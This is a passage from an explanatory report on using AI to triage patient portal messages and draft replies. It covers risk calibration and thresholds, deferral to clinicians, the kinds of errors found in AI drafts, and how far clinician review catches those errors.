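The cost rule assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its risk estimates match how often messages turn out to be urgent. For example, about 5 in every 100 messages it scores at 5% should be urgent. A model can rank messages sensibly by risk and still be badly calibrated.

Cerebral, an American online mental health company, built a system to find messages from patients in crisis, such as those with suicidal thoughts or facing domestic violence. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) give one of the few published thresholds for patient messages in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. They asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would read to avoid missing one crisis, and the group settled on 20 after discussion. In a calibrated model, that implies a threshold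 of 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. The cost rule gives 5% because it also counts the time spent reviewing real crises.

The risk scores from Cerebral's model were probably too high in daily use. Crises are rare, so the team had added extra examples to the training data, bringing them to 32% of messages. In live use, a filter of 275 words and phrases first removed most messages, and crises made up only 5.4% of those that reached the model. If nothing else differed, a message scored at 10% would have had a real risk of about 1.3%, and a cut-off of 4.8% would have escalated messages with a real risk as low as 0.6%. The team accepted this because it would produce extra false alarms rather than extra misses.

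Conversely, a model can underestimate risk in a clinic with sicker patients. About 8% of the Medicaid messages that Basu and colleagues tested described a hazard. If a developer had trained a model on messages with a 2% hazard rate, a Medicaid message that the model scored at 1% could have a real risk of about 4%.

Swaminathan and colleagues report a cut-off of 1%, but the one in live use may have been higher. The median harmless message that reached the model scored 1.9%, so a 1% cut-off would have flagged at least half of these messages, yet the system left 97% of them unflagged. In October 2022, about two in three alerts were real, and the measured sensitivity was 97.5%. That sensitivity could be an overestimate, because the team counted a missed crisis only if staff came across it in the ordinary inbox and reported it. Specialists typically dealt with a flagged message within 8 to 13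 minutes, compared with an average of more than nine hours before.

To calibrate a model locally, staff label a sample of the clinic's messages, compare the labels with the model's scores and fit a correction. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a similar correction for a language model that judges whether lung nodules are cancerous. The method converts the model's stated confidence into log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, and adjusts it on that scale. It then passes some cases to a specialist image model.

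Low thresholds are hard to check this way. Suppose staff label 1,000 messages that the model scored at about 0.2% and find two urgent ones. The true risk could be from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which includes both thresholds in the cost-rule example. A clinic would need many thousands of labelled messages to distinguish between the two thresholds.

A language model can also state its confidence, but that number may not change when it should. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 answered 83% correctly and reported an average confidence of 81%, which is close to calibrated. Mistral-7B, a small open model, answered half correctly with 99% confidence. The researchers then replaced each correct answer with an option for insufficient information. GPT-5 chose that option only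 19% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. Exam questions are much tidier than patient messages, but the test is relevant because patient messages often leave out information needed to answer them.

Good overall calibration can also hide poor calibration in one kind of case. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that was slightly underconfident overall. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, its average confidence was 73%, but it was right in only four of nine trials. Nine trials are too few for a reliable rate, but a clinic should still check calibration separately for different kinds of message, especially when two explanations compete.

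*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on choosing between urgent care, non-urgent care, self-care and asking for more information. The models' confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of 13 to 32 percentage points on the test cases. Asking for more information was the right choice at 37 points in these cases. The best model chose it at 10 of them, and Jev, a model built to give probabilities, chose it at three. When the researchers asked Jev separately whether the information was sufficient, it flagged 36 of the 37 points as lacking information, but it also flagged 54 of the 98 points where the information was sufficient.

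You et al. also chose cut-offs on one set of cases to keep these false alarms below 10%. On new cases, the rates were 15% and 16%. With only 98 cases, chance could explain part of the difference, but a clinic that had staffed for a 10% rate would have had about 50% more false alarms than it planned for.

### Choosing what to hand over

In selective prediction, an AI answers only the questions it is confident enough about and passes the rest to a person. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. With a stricter confidence cut-off, the AI makes fewer errors in the answers it gives but answers fewer questions. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) reports this trade-off for epilepsy drugs, with higher cut-offs giving more precise recommendations for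 fewer patients.

Newer methods are designed to guarantee a maximum error rate. The one in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) takes a set of questions with known answers and measures, for each possible cut-off, how often the model is wrong when it answers. It adds a margin for chance to each error rate, then picks the loosest cut-off that keeps the total under the target.

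Such a guarantee depends on new messages resembling the old ones. It also has the same weakness as overall accuracy, since the error rate can be low even when the AI misses many emergencies. A clinic would do better to set a limit on the share of urgent messages that the AI leaves in the ordinary queue.

Selective prediction is based only on how reliable the AI is, while learning to defer also accounts for how well a person would do. Developers train a second model, the "rejector", on cases that both the AI and people have judged, and use it to decide which of them should handle each new case.

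In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested methods for deciding which cases to send to a radiologist, using 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9% and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. The standard method, which assigned each case to either the AI or an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When the system could also assign cases to a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with radiologists reading 38% of the cases.

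One version of the rejector reached 97.5% accuracy using only the condition the reader was looking for, without the image or the AI's answer. That suggests a clinic might gain a lot from a simple rule about which topics go to whom. But Sun and colleagues combined the radiologists' readings into one pooled reader, which may not behave like an individual nurse on duty. Accuracy also treats a missed finding and a false alarm as equally bad, so the method would need different weights before a clinic used it to judge urgency.

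Staff time is limited too. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves how best to assign tasks when each person or AI can take only a fixed share of them. Each task should go to whoever has the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a "shadow price", a penalty for using some of that person's or AI's limited capacity. If clinicians can take 10% of messages, they should get the 10% where their expected accuracy exceeds the AI's by the most.

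The riskiest messages may not be the ones where review helps most. A message about crushing chest pain needs action, but its urgency is obvious. A clinician's judgement may add more to a message that mentions a sore calf after a question about tablets. In the cost rule, s therefore varies from message to message, so a clinic with limited staff should rank messages by s × p instead of by p alone. C_r also includes the shadow price. When a reviewer is busy 95% of the time, each extra review delays everyone behind it, which makes C_r far higher than three minutes' pay.

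Wu and colleagues' method uses the right answer after each task to learn who is better at what. A clinic rarely gets that information. If a nurse treats a message as routine and the patient goes to another hospital that night, the clinic may never hear about it.

### Who sets the threshold

Clinics often start setting the threshold by considering how much work their staff can do. Duke University's health system used a model from Epic to predict which patients would return to hospital after discharge. According to *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring*, staff could offer extra help after about a quarter of discharges, so Duke set the cut-off to flag the 25% of patients at highest risk. The software accepted only fixed cut-offs, so Duke had to keep checking that the one it chose still flagged 25%. This method keeps the workload manageable, but on a day with unusually many urgent cases,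 some of them will fall below the cut-off.

Other clinicians have set the threshold by first choosing what share of alerts must be correct. *Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* reports that clinicians required a positive predictive value of 75% for a model that predicts death within 60 days. At that value, a filter that caught 18 urgent messages in the 1,000-message day could raise only 6 false alarms. That limit would suit alerts that prompt end-of-life conversations better than alerts for emergencies, where most clinics would accept more false alarms to avoid missing an urgent message.

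A high threshold is safer when combined with fixed rules. *Implementation of an opioid use disorder (OUD) machine-learning phenotype in real-time* describes an emergency department trial with few staff to check alerts. The team chose a threshold that kept false alarms low. Separate rules flagged patients who scored below the threshold, such as those who had received the overdose-reversal drug naloxone before reaching hospital.

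The number of alerts also isn't enough to estimate staff hours. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* points out that the extra work depends on how staff handle repeated alerts about one patient and on how many alerts concern risks clinicians already know about. For example, a patient who sends five worried messages in an evening might need only one phone call.

Vendors can build a cut-off into their product. Hospitals can look up the resulting accuracy of radiology tools because the FDA publishes summaries of the devices it clears. Mastrianni and colleagues collected figures for 12 tools that detect blocked brain arteries and found an average sensitivity of 92% and specificity of 91%. Vendors and health systems seldom publish accuracy figures or cut-offs for message-sorting tools.

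Regulators can set thresholds too, though not always for individual messages. Utah ties the amount of review in its prescription pilots to how often clinicians agree with the AI.

### Whether harm can have a price

Some people object to weighing review time against missed strokes because nobody can say how many three-minute reviews one missed stroke is worth. Reviews take some of a nurse's time, whereas a missed stroke may leave a patient unable to speak, so the harms differ in kind and fall on different people.

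But any threshold implies a judgment about how much reviewer time is worth using to find one more urgent message, even if nobody has written that judgment down. A clinic that chooses the first cut-off in the 1,000-message day has decided not to use about six hours of reviewers' time to find one more. Reading every message in order of arrival, without choosing a threshold, has the same effect as flagging nothing.

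Doctors already make such judgements without numbers. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very likely, because it can kill quickly. They want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

Unwritten thresholds can be inconsistent. Guidelines recommend drugs to prevent blood clots in hospital patients at "high risk", but don't define "high". Mittman, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?*, asked 214 doctors at the Cleveland Clinic what risk counts as high, and the median answer was 5%. In the hospitals' records, patients with a predicted risk of 1.25% had an even chance of receiving the drugs. A cost-effectiveness model that valued a year of healthy life at $100,000 gave a threshold of 1%. When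 the researchers ignored cost, the threshold was 0.3%, and every patient qualified for the drugs.

The doctors' behaviour doesn't imply a precise risk threshold, because 61% of patients received the drugs but only 26% had a predicted risk above 1.25%. Their behaviour differed even more from the 5% threshold they stated, under which fewer than 4% of patients would have counted as high risk.

The objection is stronger when it is about who chooses the trade-off. Cerebral's team lists no patients among the six people it surveyed. A single threshold can also work less well for some groups than others. If a model gives lower scores to patients who describe symptoms in colloquial language, more of their urgent messages will fall below the threshold.

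A clinic can choose between realistic options without deciding exactly how many reviews it is worth doing to prevent one miss. With perfect reviewers, the lower cut-off in the 1,000-message day is the best of the four settings if that number is anywhere from 124 to 1,716. A clinician who would accept 200 reviews per miss prevented and one who would accept 1,500 can therefore agree on the cut-off.

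## What goes wrong in AI-drafted replies

A sorted message usually reaches the reviewer with a draft reply attached. Some mistakes in the draft are obvious to anyone who reads it next to the patient's message, but the reviewer will notice others only by opening the chart or thinking about what the draft should have said.

Suppose the woman with the sore calf signs her message "Ellen". Her chart shows that she takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body lose water and salt, and that she had a blood clot eight years ago. The AI drafts this reply:

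> Dear Robert, thank you for your message. I'm sorry to hear that you have been feeling dizzy. This is common in the first weeks on lisinopril, and it is fine to take the tablet at night instead. Your prostate test came back normal. Your calf is probably sore from sitting still on the flight, and ibuprofen and gentle stretching should help.

A reviewer needs no medical training to see that the wrong name and the prostate result in the draft belong to another patient.

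The reviewer can find two more errors only by checking the chart. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys of someone who takes lisinopril with a diuretic, and the draft doesn't account for the earlier clot, which makes a new one more likely.

The remaining errors take clinical judgement to find. The draft describes a possible clot as a strain and has no questions about calf swelling or shortness of breath. It also lacks safety-net advice, which explains what changes should make a patient seek help and how soon. The reply should tell Ellen to call an ambulance if she has chest pain or trouble breathing. The missing questions and advice are errors of omission, which are hard to spot because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

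A nurse could fix the name and delete the prostate result in a few seconds. The draft would then read well, but it would still include the advice that Ellen stretch a leg that may contain a clot. Visible errors can be serious too, since sending Robert's result to Ellen would breach his privacy. A wrong name may also help if it makes the reviewer suspicious of the rest of the draft.

### The Stanford error list

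The most detailed catalogue of drafting errors comes from Stanford. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 146,681 patient messages from 11 specialties between October 2024 and January 2025, each with its AI draft and the reply the clinician sent. The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the drafts.

Physicians and researchers began by listing 37 kinds of error from experience. OpenAI's o3-mini model then read 1,000 triplets, labelled the errors it found and proposed 13 new codes for errors that didn't fit the existing ones. A physician removed duplicates, reorganised the list, added codes where one was too broad and worked through another 100 messages by hand. The final list has 59 error codes in five domains. Because o3-mini could see the clinician's reply, it may have been better at finding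 errors the clinician had corrected than omissions the clinician had also made.

Most of the errors in Ellen's draft have their own code, including a wrong name in the greeting, wrong patient data, missed escalation and missing safety-net instructions. The table gives an invented example for each domain and the number of drafts, out of 100 reviewed, in which a physician found such an error. A draft can count in more than one row.

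| Domain | Invented example | Drafts affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | Suggesting rest to a patient who needs a same-day check | 54 |
| Communication quality and readability | Telling a patient to stop a tablet, then to take it with food | 16 |
| Bias and stigmatisation | Calling a patient who couldn't afford a drug "non-compliant" | 2 |
| Accessibility | Asking a deaf patient to phone the clinic | 1 |
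| Privacy and security | Telling a parent what a teenager told the doctor in confidence | 0 |

The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts. Chen and colleagues chose half of the sample from drafts that an AI checker had flagged, so 57% is not the general error rate. The checker flagged only 20% to 22% of the 1,570 drafts it processed, depending on the version.

The figures still allow a rough estimate of the share of all drafts that are faulty. If all 50 flagged drafts in the sample were faulty, then 7 of the 50 unflagged ones were too, and the overall share would be about a third. If flagged drafts were no more likely to be faulty than the others, it would be 57%. The true figure probably lies between the two, but one physician's reading of 100 drafts is too little to estimate it very precisely.

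An error in clinical reasoning is also not always dangerous. The physician found many more violations of the clinic's own procedures than the checker did, and these seem to account for some of the 54. Telling a patient to book through the wrong desk is a nuisance, but it is much less serious than missing a clot, which can be fatal.

The checker's first version found communication problems in 37 of the 100 drafts and clinical reasoning errors in 43, while the physician found them in 16 and 54. It often flagged straightforward drafts for ambiguous or conflicting instructions. Error counts that rely on software may therefore overstate communication problems and understate clinical ones. Such software is particularly weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges had trouble detecting what was missing from clinical notes, and that none of the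 five kinds of remedy it tested made them reliable.

### Which parts of a reply go wrong

*Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025), a study at Ohio State University, divided replying into five tasks. Two primary care physicians read 201 drafts that Epic's tool had written with GPT-3.5 in reply to real messages. They noted where each draft did a task well and where it fell short, and a draft could do both in the same task.

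| Task | Drafts with a strength | Drafts with a problem | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building rapport | 87 | 35 | Repeats the patient's words but misses the question |
| Gathering information | 43 | 60 | Asks about something other than the main problem |
| Giving information | 43 | 89 | Explains blood donation to a patient asking about donating a kidney |
| Arranging next steps | 73 | 39 | Agrees to a blood test when the doctor first needs to know more |
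| Responding to emotion | 9 | 17 | Ignores distress that the patient has described |

The drafts were best at the parts of a reply that vary least between patients, such as thanking someone for an update or explaining how to get a blood test. They did worse when the reply depended on what the individual patient needed to know.

Of the 89 drafts with a problem in giving information, 58 failed to answer the patient's need, 32 were wrong about how the clinic works and 21 gave plainly wrong information, each in the judgment of at least one physician. Some drafts had more than one of these faults. Plainly wrong information appeared in about 10% of all drafts, much less often than a failure to answer the patient's need.

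The 60 drafts with information-gathering problems contained misplaced or redundant questions, and the 39 with next-step problems proposed inappropriate or premature steps. A redundant question mostly wastes time, but a premature step can do more harm because a patient with a blood test booked may reasonably assume that someone has already considered what might be wrong. Drafts can also contain too few questions. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, found that small open models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies.

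The Ohio State physicians read the drafts without the patients' charts, so they would have missed an error like the ibuprofen in Ellen's reply, and the count of 21 drafts with wrong information is probably too low. GPT-3.5 also lacked much of the chart. For general messages, it received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but no medication list or visit notes. But the pilot team had picked messages for their variety and complexity, which may have made errors more common than in an ordinary inbox.

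About three in four drafts had at least one problem, yet on average the two physicians said they would use some part of 57% of the drafts for general messages and 45% of the drafts for clerical messages. Using part of a flawed draft isn't necessarily careless, since a doctor can keep a good opening paragraph and rewrite the rest. Still, the physicians who stayed to the end of the pilot voted unanimously against adopting the tool.

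Mistakes about how the clinic works don't fit neatly with either the visible errors or the clinical ones. A long-serving receptionist might notice at once that a draft names the wrong booking line, while a doctor covering from another site might not. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) reports that physicians edited scheduling content so often that these edits took more time in total than any other kind.

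### How often a draft could cause harm

The systematic review by Hu and colleagues covers 23 studies, mostly of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and describes the potential harms of AI drafts as minimal. Raters generally judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' replies. The review also notes that drafts were less reliable on complex questions and sometimes contained invented facts. In one study, involving teenagers' accounts and the relatives who wrote on their behalf, GPT-4 twice disclosed confidential information that nobody had asked for.

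But the studies had no common definition of harm. The review cites four that rated it, and between them they counted unfriendly or biased wording as well as wrong content that could endanger a patient. None of the 23 studies involved patients who had received AI-drafted replies during a pilot, so "minimal" describes the harm clinicians thought might happen, judging from the text.

The review's most alarming figure is that, in about 7% of assessments in one study, oncologists judged that an AI draft could cause severe harm if nobody edited it. The study, *The effect of using a large language model to respond* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), was a simulation at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios in which cancer patients asked about symptoms, an oncologist edited them, and GPT-4 then drafted the replies. Six radiation oncologists made 156 assessments, since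 some drafts had two reviewers. They judged that the draft could cause severe harm in 11 assessments and death in one.

Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was or didn't make the urgency clear. Fewer were harmful because of errors in medical knowledge. The drafts averaged 169 words, compared with 34 for the oncologists' own replies, and a reviewer could easily mistake the extra length for thoroughness. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice but were less likely to tell the patient to come in.

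The 7% figure probably overstates the risk in an ordinary inbox, where many messages ask for refills or appointments, because every message in the simulation described a symptom and every patient had cancer. For a clinic that uses AI drafts mainly for symptom questions, 7% may be a better estimate than an average across all messages.

A newer review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, generally found no major harmful errors in the studies it covered, though it found occasional inaccuracies, and physicians in one study rated a few answers as potentially harmful. Part of the disagreement may come from what raters were looking for, because an accurate answer can still be unsafe. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested chatbots' answers about shingles. Every chatbot had a median accuracy score of 4.00, but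 the researchers classed 66 of the 230 answers as potentially unsafe, often because they didn't say when to seek urgent care, for instance when shingles affects the eye.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on cases that primary care doctors might send to a specialist. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and most of the severe errors (more than 80%) were again omissions. Neither study tested drafts for a patient portal, and specialist cases are harder than most portal messages. But in both studies, as in the Boston simulation, the worst errors tended to be hidden.

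### Drafts that draw on more of the chart

If missing information causes many of these errors, giving the model more of the chart should help. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), a Mayo Clinic study, gives some support for this. Six clinicians rated three drafts for each of 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. One was Epic's own draft, from a model the paper doesn't name. The other two came from hospital-run systems in which Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the hospital's records and either GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reply.

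Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.27 for GPT-4.1's and 4.39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The clinicians judged that about 70% of the hospital systems' drafts needed no editing, while 28% of Epic's needed none. They criticised some of Epic's drafts for offering sympathy and general information without answering the question.

The difference in correctness was smaller than the differences in completeness and empathy. The clinicians also agreed least about correctness. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.25 for correctness and 0.61 for empathy. The ratings are therefore a weaker guide to safety than to style.

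Their comments describe several clinical errors. All three systems gave one man with prostate cancer the wrong interval for repeating his PSA test, a blood test used to monitor the disease, by telling him to have it every six months. A Gemini 2.5 Pro draft mentioned a medication that was not in the patient's chart, and another told a patient to fast before a PSA test. Needless fasting is a minor problem, but the wrong testing interval could delay the discovery of a relapse or lead to unnecessary tests.

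Cao and colleagues didn't check every draft for errors, so these examples can't show how common such mistakes are or which system made fewer. The hospital systems differed from Epic's in their instructions and record access as well as their models, and the study can't separate these effects. The researchers also excluded simple administrative requests and messages that depended on attachments or earlier conversations the models couldn't access, both of which are common in an ordinary inbox.

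More chart access may also make the remaining errors harder to see. A reviewer can tell at a glance that a draft is vague, but has to open the medication list to learn that the patient doesn't take the drug it mentions. Correct personal details elsewhere in the draft could make that check seem unnecessary.

### What is known about 2026 models

Studies of AI drafting mostly use models much older than the latest ones. Most of the live pilots that Guo and colleagues reviewed used GPT-4, and the Ohio State drafts came from the older GPT-3.5. The newest models named in the drafting studies described here are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, all from 2025. Epic's drafts in the Mayo comparison answered messages from early 2026, but the model isn't named, so they provide little evidence of what the latest models can do.

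Newer models probably make fewer crude mistakes, such as explaining the wrong kind of donation. They may also miss fewer urgent cases, but this is less certain, and the best evidence comes from related tasks. In *ELICITED* (2026), a test in which models gather information and then assign one of five urgency levels, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 still rated some patients as less urgent than they were. They were less likely than several open models to be wrong by two or more levels, and they reported lower confidence when they made a severe error. If this is also true when they draft replies, their reported confidence could help a clinic decide which drafts need a closer look.

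AI agents still have trouble asking the right questions before they act. Agents in *PatientAgentBench* sometimes processed a routine refill without checking for new symptoms or drug interactions. They also tended to judge symptoms one at a time, which can lead them to miss a serious illness that appears as several mild complaints. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the safety checks but only 36% of the triage checks, fewer than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, which passed 60%. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the Claude models scored better on triage but were inconsistent, often questioning the patient thoroughly in one case and acting too soon in the next. If their drafts vary in the same way, a reviewer could infer little about the next draft from a series of careful ones.

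## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

The Stanford drafts provide some evidence of what clinicians notice in an ordinary inbox. Among the 1,570 drafts that their AI checker had processed, Chen and colleagues compared the ones clinicians used with the ones they discarded. The 132 used drafts contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), while the 1,438 discarded drafts contained 989 (0.69 per draft). Clinicians therefore tended to use drafts with fewer errors, but a few kinds of error were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

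### Used and discarded drafts

| Error label | Frequency in used drafts compared with discarded ones (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Incomplete answer to the patient's question | −8.0 |
| Lack of empathy | −4.0 |
| Another patient's data | −2.4 |
| Wrong name in the greeting | −2.3 |
| Other possible causes not considered | +0.3 |
| Missing safety-net advice | +0.4 |
| Wrong guideline or standard of care | +0.9 |
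| Missed escalation | +1.1 |

Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern. They thought obvious flaws would discourage clinicians from using a draft, while subtler clinical errors might go unnoticed.

The increases are too small to show that subtle errors slip through more often. The paper doesn't state whether the percentages are shares of drafts or of errors. If they are shares of drafts, each used draft counts for about 0.8 points, so the rise in missing safety-net advice is smaller than the effect of a single draft, and one fewer missed escalation would have cut the rise in missed escalations from 1.1 points to about 0.3. If they are shares of errors, each of the 36 errors counts for 2.8 points, and the increases are even weaker evidence. The fall in incomplete answers is better supported, since as a share of drafts it means about 11 fewer incomplete answers than expected.

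On the 100 drafts that a physician also labelled, the checker found 58% of the specific errors the physician had found, and only 44% of its own labels were right. It also read the AI's original drafts, before any editing. A nurse may have added missing safety-net advice before sending, so an error in a used draft didn't necessarily reach the patient.

Discarding a draft also doesn't mean that the clinician caught an error. The checker flagged 307 drafts in all, so at least 1,131 of the discarded drafts had no flag. Some of these may have been too long, or the clinician may have found it quicker to write two lines from scratch.

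### Replies that come to resemble the draft

In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) examined how clinicians edit AI drafts, using a Boston simulation of messages from cancer patients. Six oncologists each answered 26 messages in their own words, then edited GPT-4's draft replies until they were fit to send. Physicians sorted the content of the replies into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home.

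The edited replies had a similar mix of content to the drafts and a clearly different mix from the replies the oncologists wrote alone. They averaged 160 words, nine fewer than the drafts and nearly five times as many as the oncologists' own replies.

The oncologists' agreement with each other on clinical content also rose when they had a draft, from 0.10 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise was inevitable, because two people who edit the same text will keep many of the same sentences. But the researchers suspected that the oncologists had also adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of using the draft to express their own.

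If reviewers tend to adopt a draft's errors, errors about urgency are the greatest concern, since most of the harmful drafts got the urgency wrong or failed to convey it. When several doctors judge a message independently, their mistakes will often differ, and a colleague may correct one. If they all start with a draft that presents an emergency as routine, they may all make the same mistake.

The published harm ratings are for unedited drafts, so they don't show how many dangerous passages the oncologists removed. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits and 7.7% would have been risky. The remaining third or so needed changes for reasons other than serious danger, so an oncologist could edit a reply heavily without making it safer.

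The simulation dates from 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Later experiments have tested more directly whether doctors notice AI errors, mostly in diagnoses rather than messages.

### Physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether physicians follow errors planted in AI advice. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

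Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The adjusted gap was larger for the final diagnosis, at 18 points. The physician's top choice was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the reasoning score in them fell by about 28 points. The drop may have been larger among physicians who read the bad advice, because NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

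Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which those who received wrong recommendations were less accurate than they had been unaided.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong, while very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

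Planted errors may be more or less convincing than the ones an AI makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used an AI system's own mistakes. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether the cited sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

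The paper's counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The physician had initially been right in 48 of those but gave up the right answer in 17. In the other 44, the physician had also been wrong at first, and none of these decisions ended up right. The physicians therefore caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, a sensitivity of 34%.

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought a source cited by CORA supported its wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought no source did. The numbers are small, and the physicians may have judged the sources more favorably because CORA had already persuaded them. Still, checking the sources seems to have protected them only when they found no support for CORA's answer.

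*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that physicians rarely switched from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one, but that wrong suggestions were more likely to sway them when they came early. Every physician in the study had committed to an answer before seeing CORA's. A nurse reviewing a draft usually reads it before forming a view, which could make her easier to mislead.

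Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung diagnosis. According to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those readings, adopting the AI's error made the pathologist less accurate. Some of the other 108 may still have been wrong. But a pathologist can check the AI's answer directly against the tissue slide.

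Specialists can also be good at spotting invented facts. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, Google's medical AI system. The paper concludes that cardiologists overseeing the system usually identify such errors, but the 6.5% excludes any they overlooked. The examples are also errors a reader can check, such as a feature of the heart that wasn't in the scan report.

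### How messages differ from diagnosis

Researchers in a diagnosis trial ask the physician what is wrong with the patient. Ellen asks in her message whether she can take her tablet at night, and the nurse has to decide whether the draft answers that question. The nurse could do this well without considering what is wrong with Ellen's calf.

Trial cases also contain the facts needed to reach an answer, so a physician in the Pakistani trial who ignored the flawed advice could still work out the diagnosis. Portal messages often lack those facts, and the right reply may be a question or a phone call. A nurse who distrusts Ellen's draft, for example, has to find out whether the calf is swollen.

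The Pakistani physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, probably far more than clinicians spend on most inbox replies. Errors appeared in half of their cases and in 12 of the radiologists' 50. Such frequent errors might have made some participants suspicious. If so, reviewers in a clinic, who see fewer dangerous mistakes, would miss a larger share of them. But the researchers chose errors that would mislead, while many errors in real drafts are easy to spot, such as a wrong name.

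Review is easier in some ways in an inbox than in a diagnosis trial, because a doctor may know the patient well, and a nurse can ask a colleague or ring the patient before deciding. The percentages from those trials therefore can't predict how many bad drafts reach patients, but they make it hard to believe that training and a professional licence are enough to protect a reviewer from bad advice.

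### How much clinicians say they check

In everyday work, clinicians often don't read everything an AI writes for them. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of 126 respondents, 56 used AI at least weekly for clinical documents, mainly referral letters and discharge summaries. These users reported checking an average of 70.3% of the AI's outputs line by line before adding them to the record.

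Almost two-thirds of the users had already found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who had found one reported checking 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who hadn't. Users who trusted the AI more tended to check less, although the link was modest. Trust could lead people to check less, but checking less could also increase trust because people would find fewer reasons for distrust.

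Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that the unchecked 30% may not be due to carelessness. Experienced users may concentrate on the documents and passages where they expect errors and skim the rest. That would be sensible if they knew where the errors were. A nurse might reasonably check every dose in a draft and skim the greeting, but she would miss the problem with Ellen's calf if she also skimmed what looked like ordinary self-care advice.

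The figures are self-reported, and people tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true rate could be lower than 70%. The figures also come from one hospital and are mostly about ChatGPT, which staff opened separately from the hospital's records. Staff at hospitals that build drafting into the inbox may have different habits.

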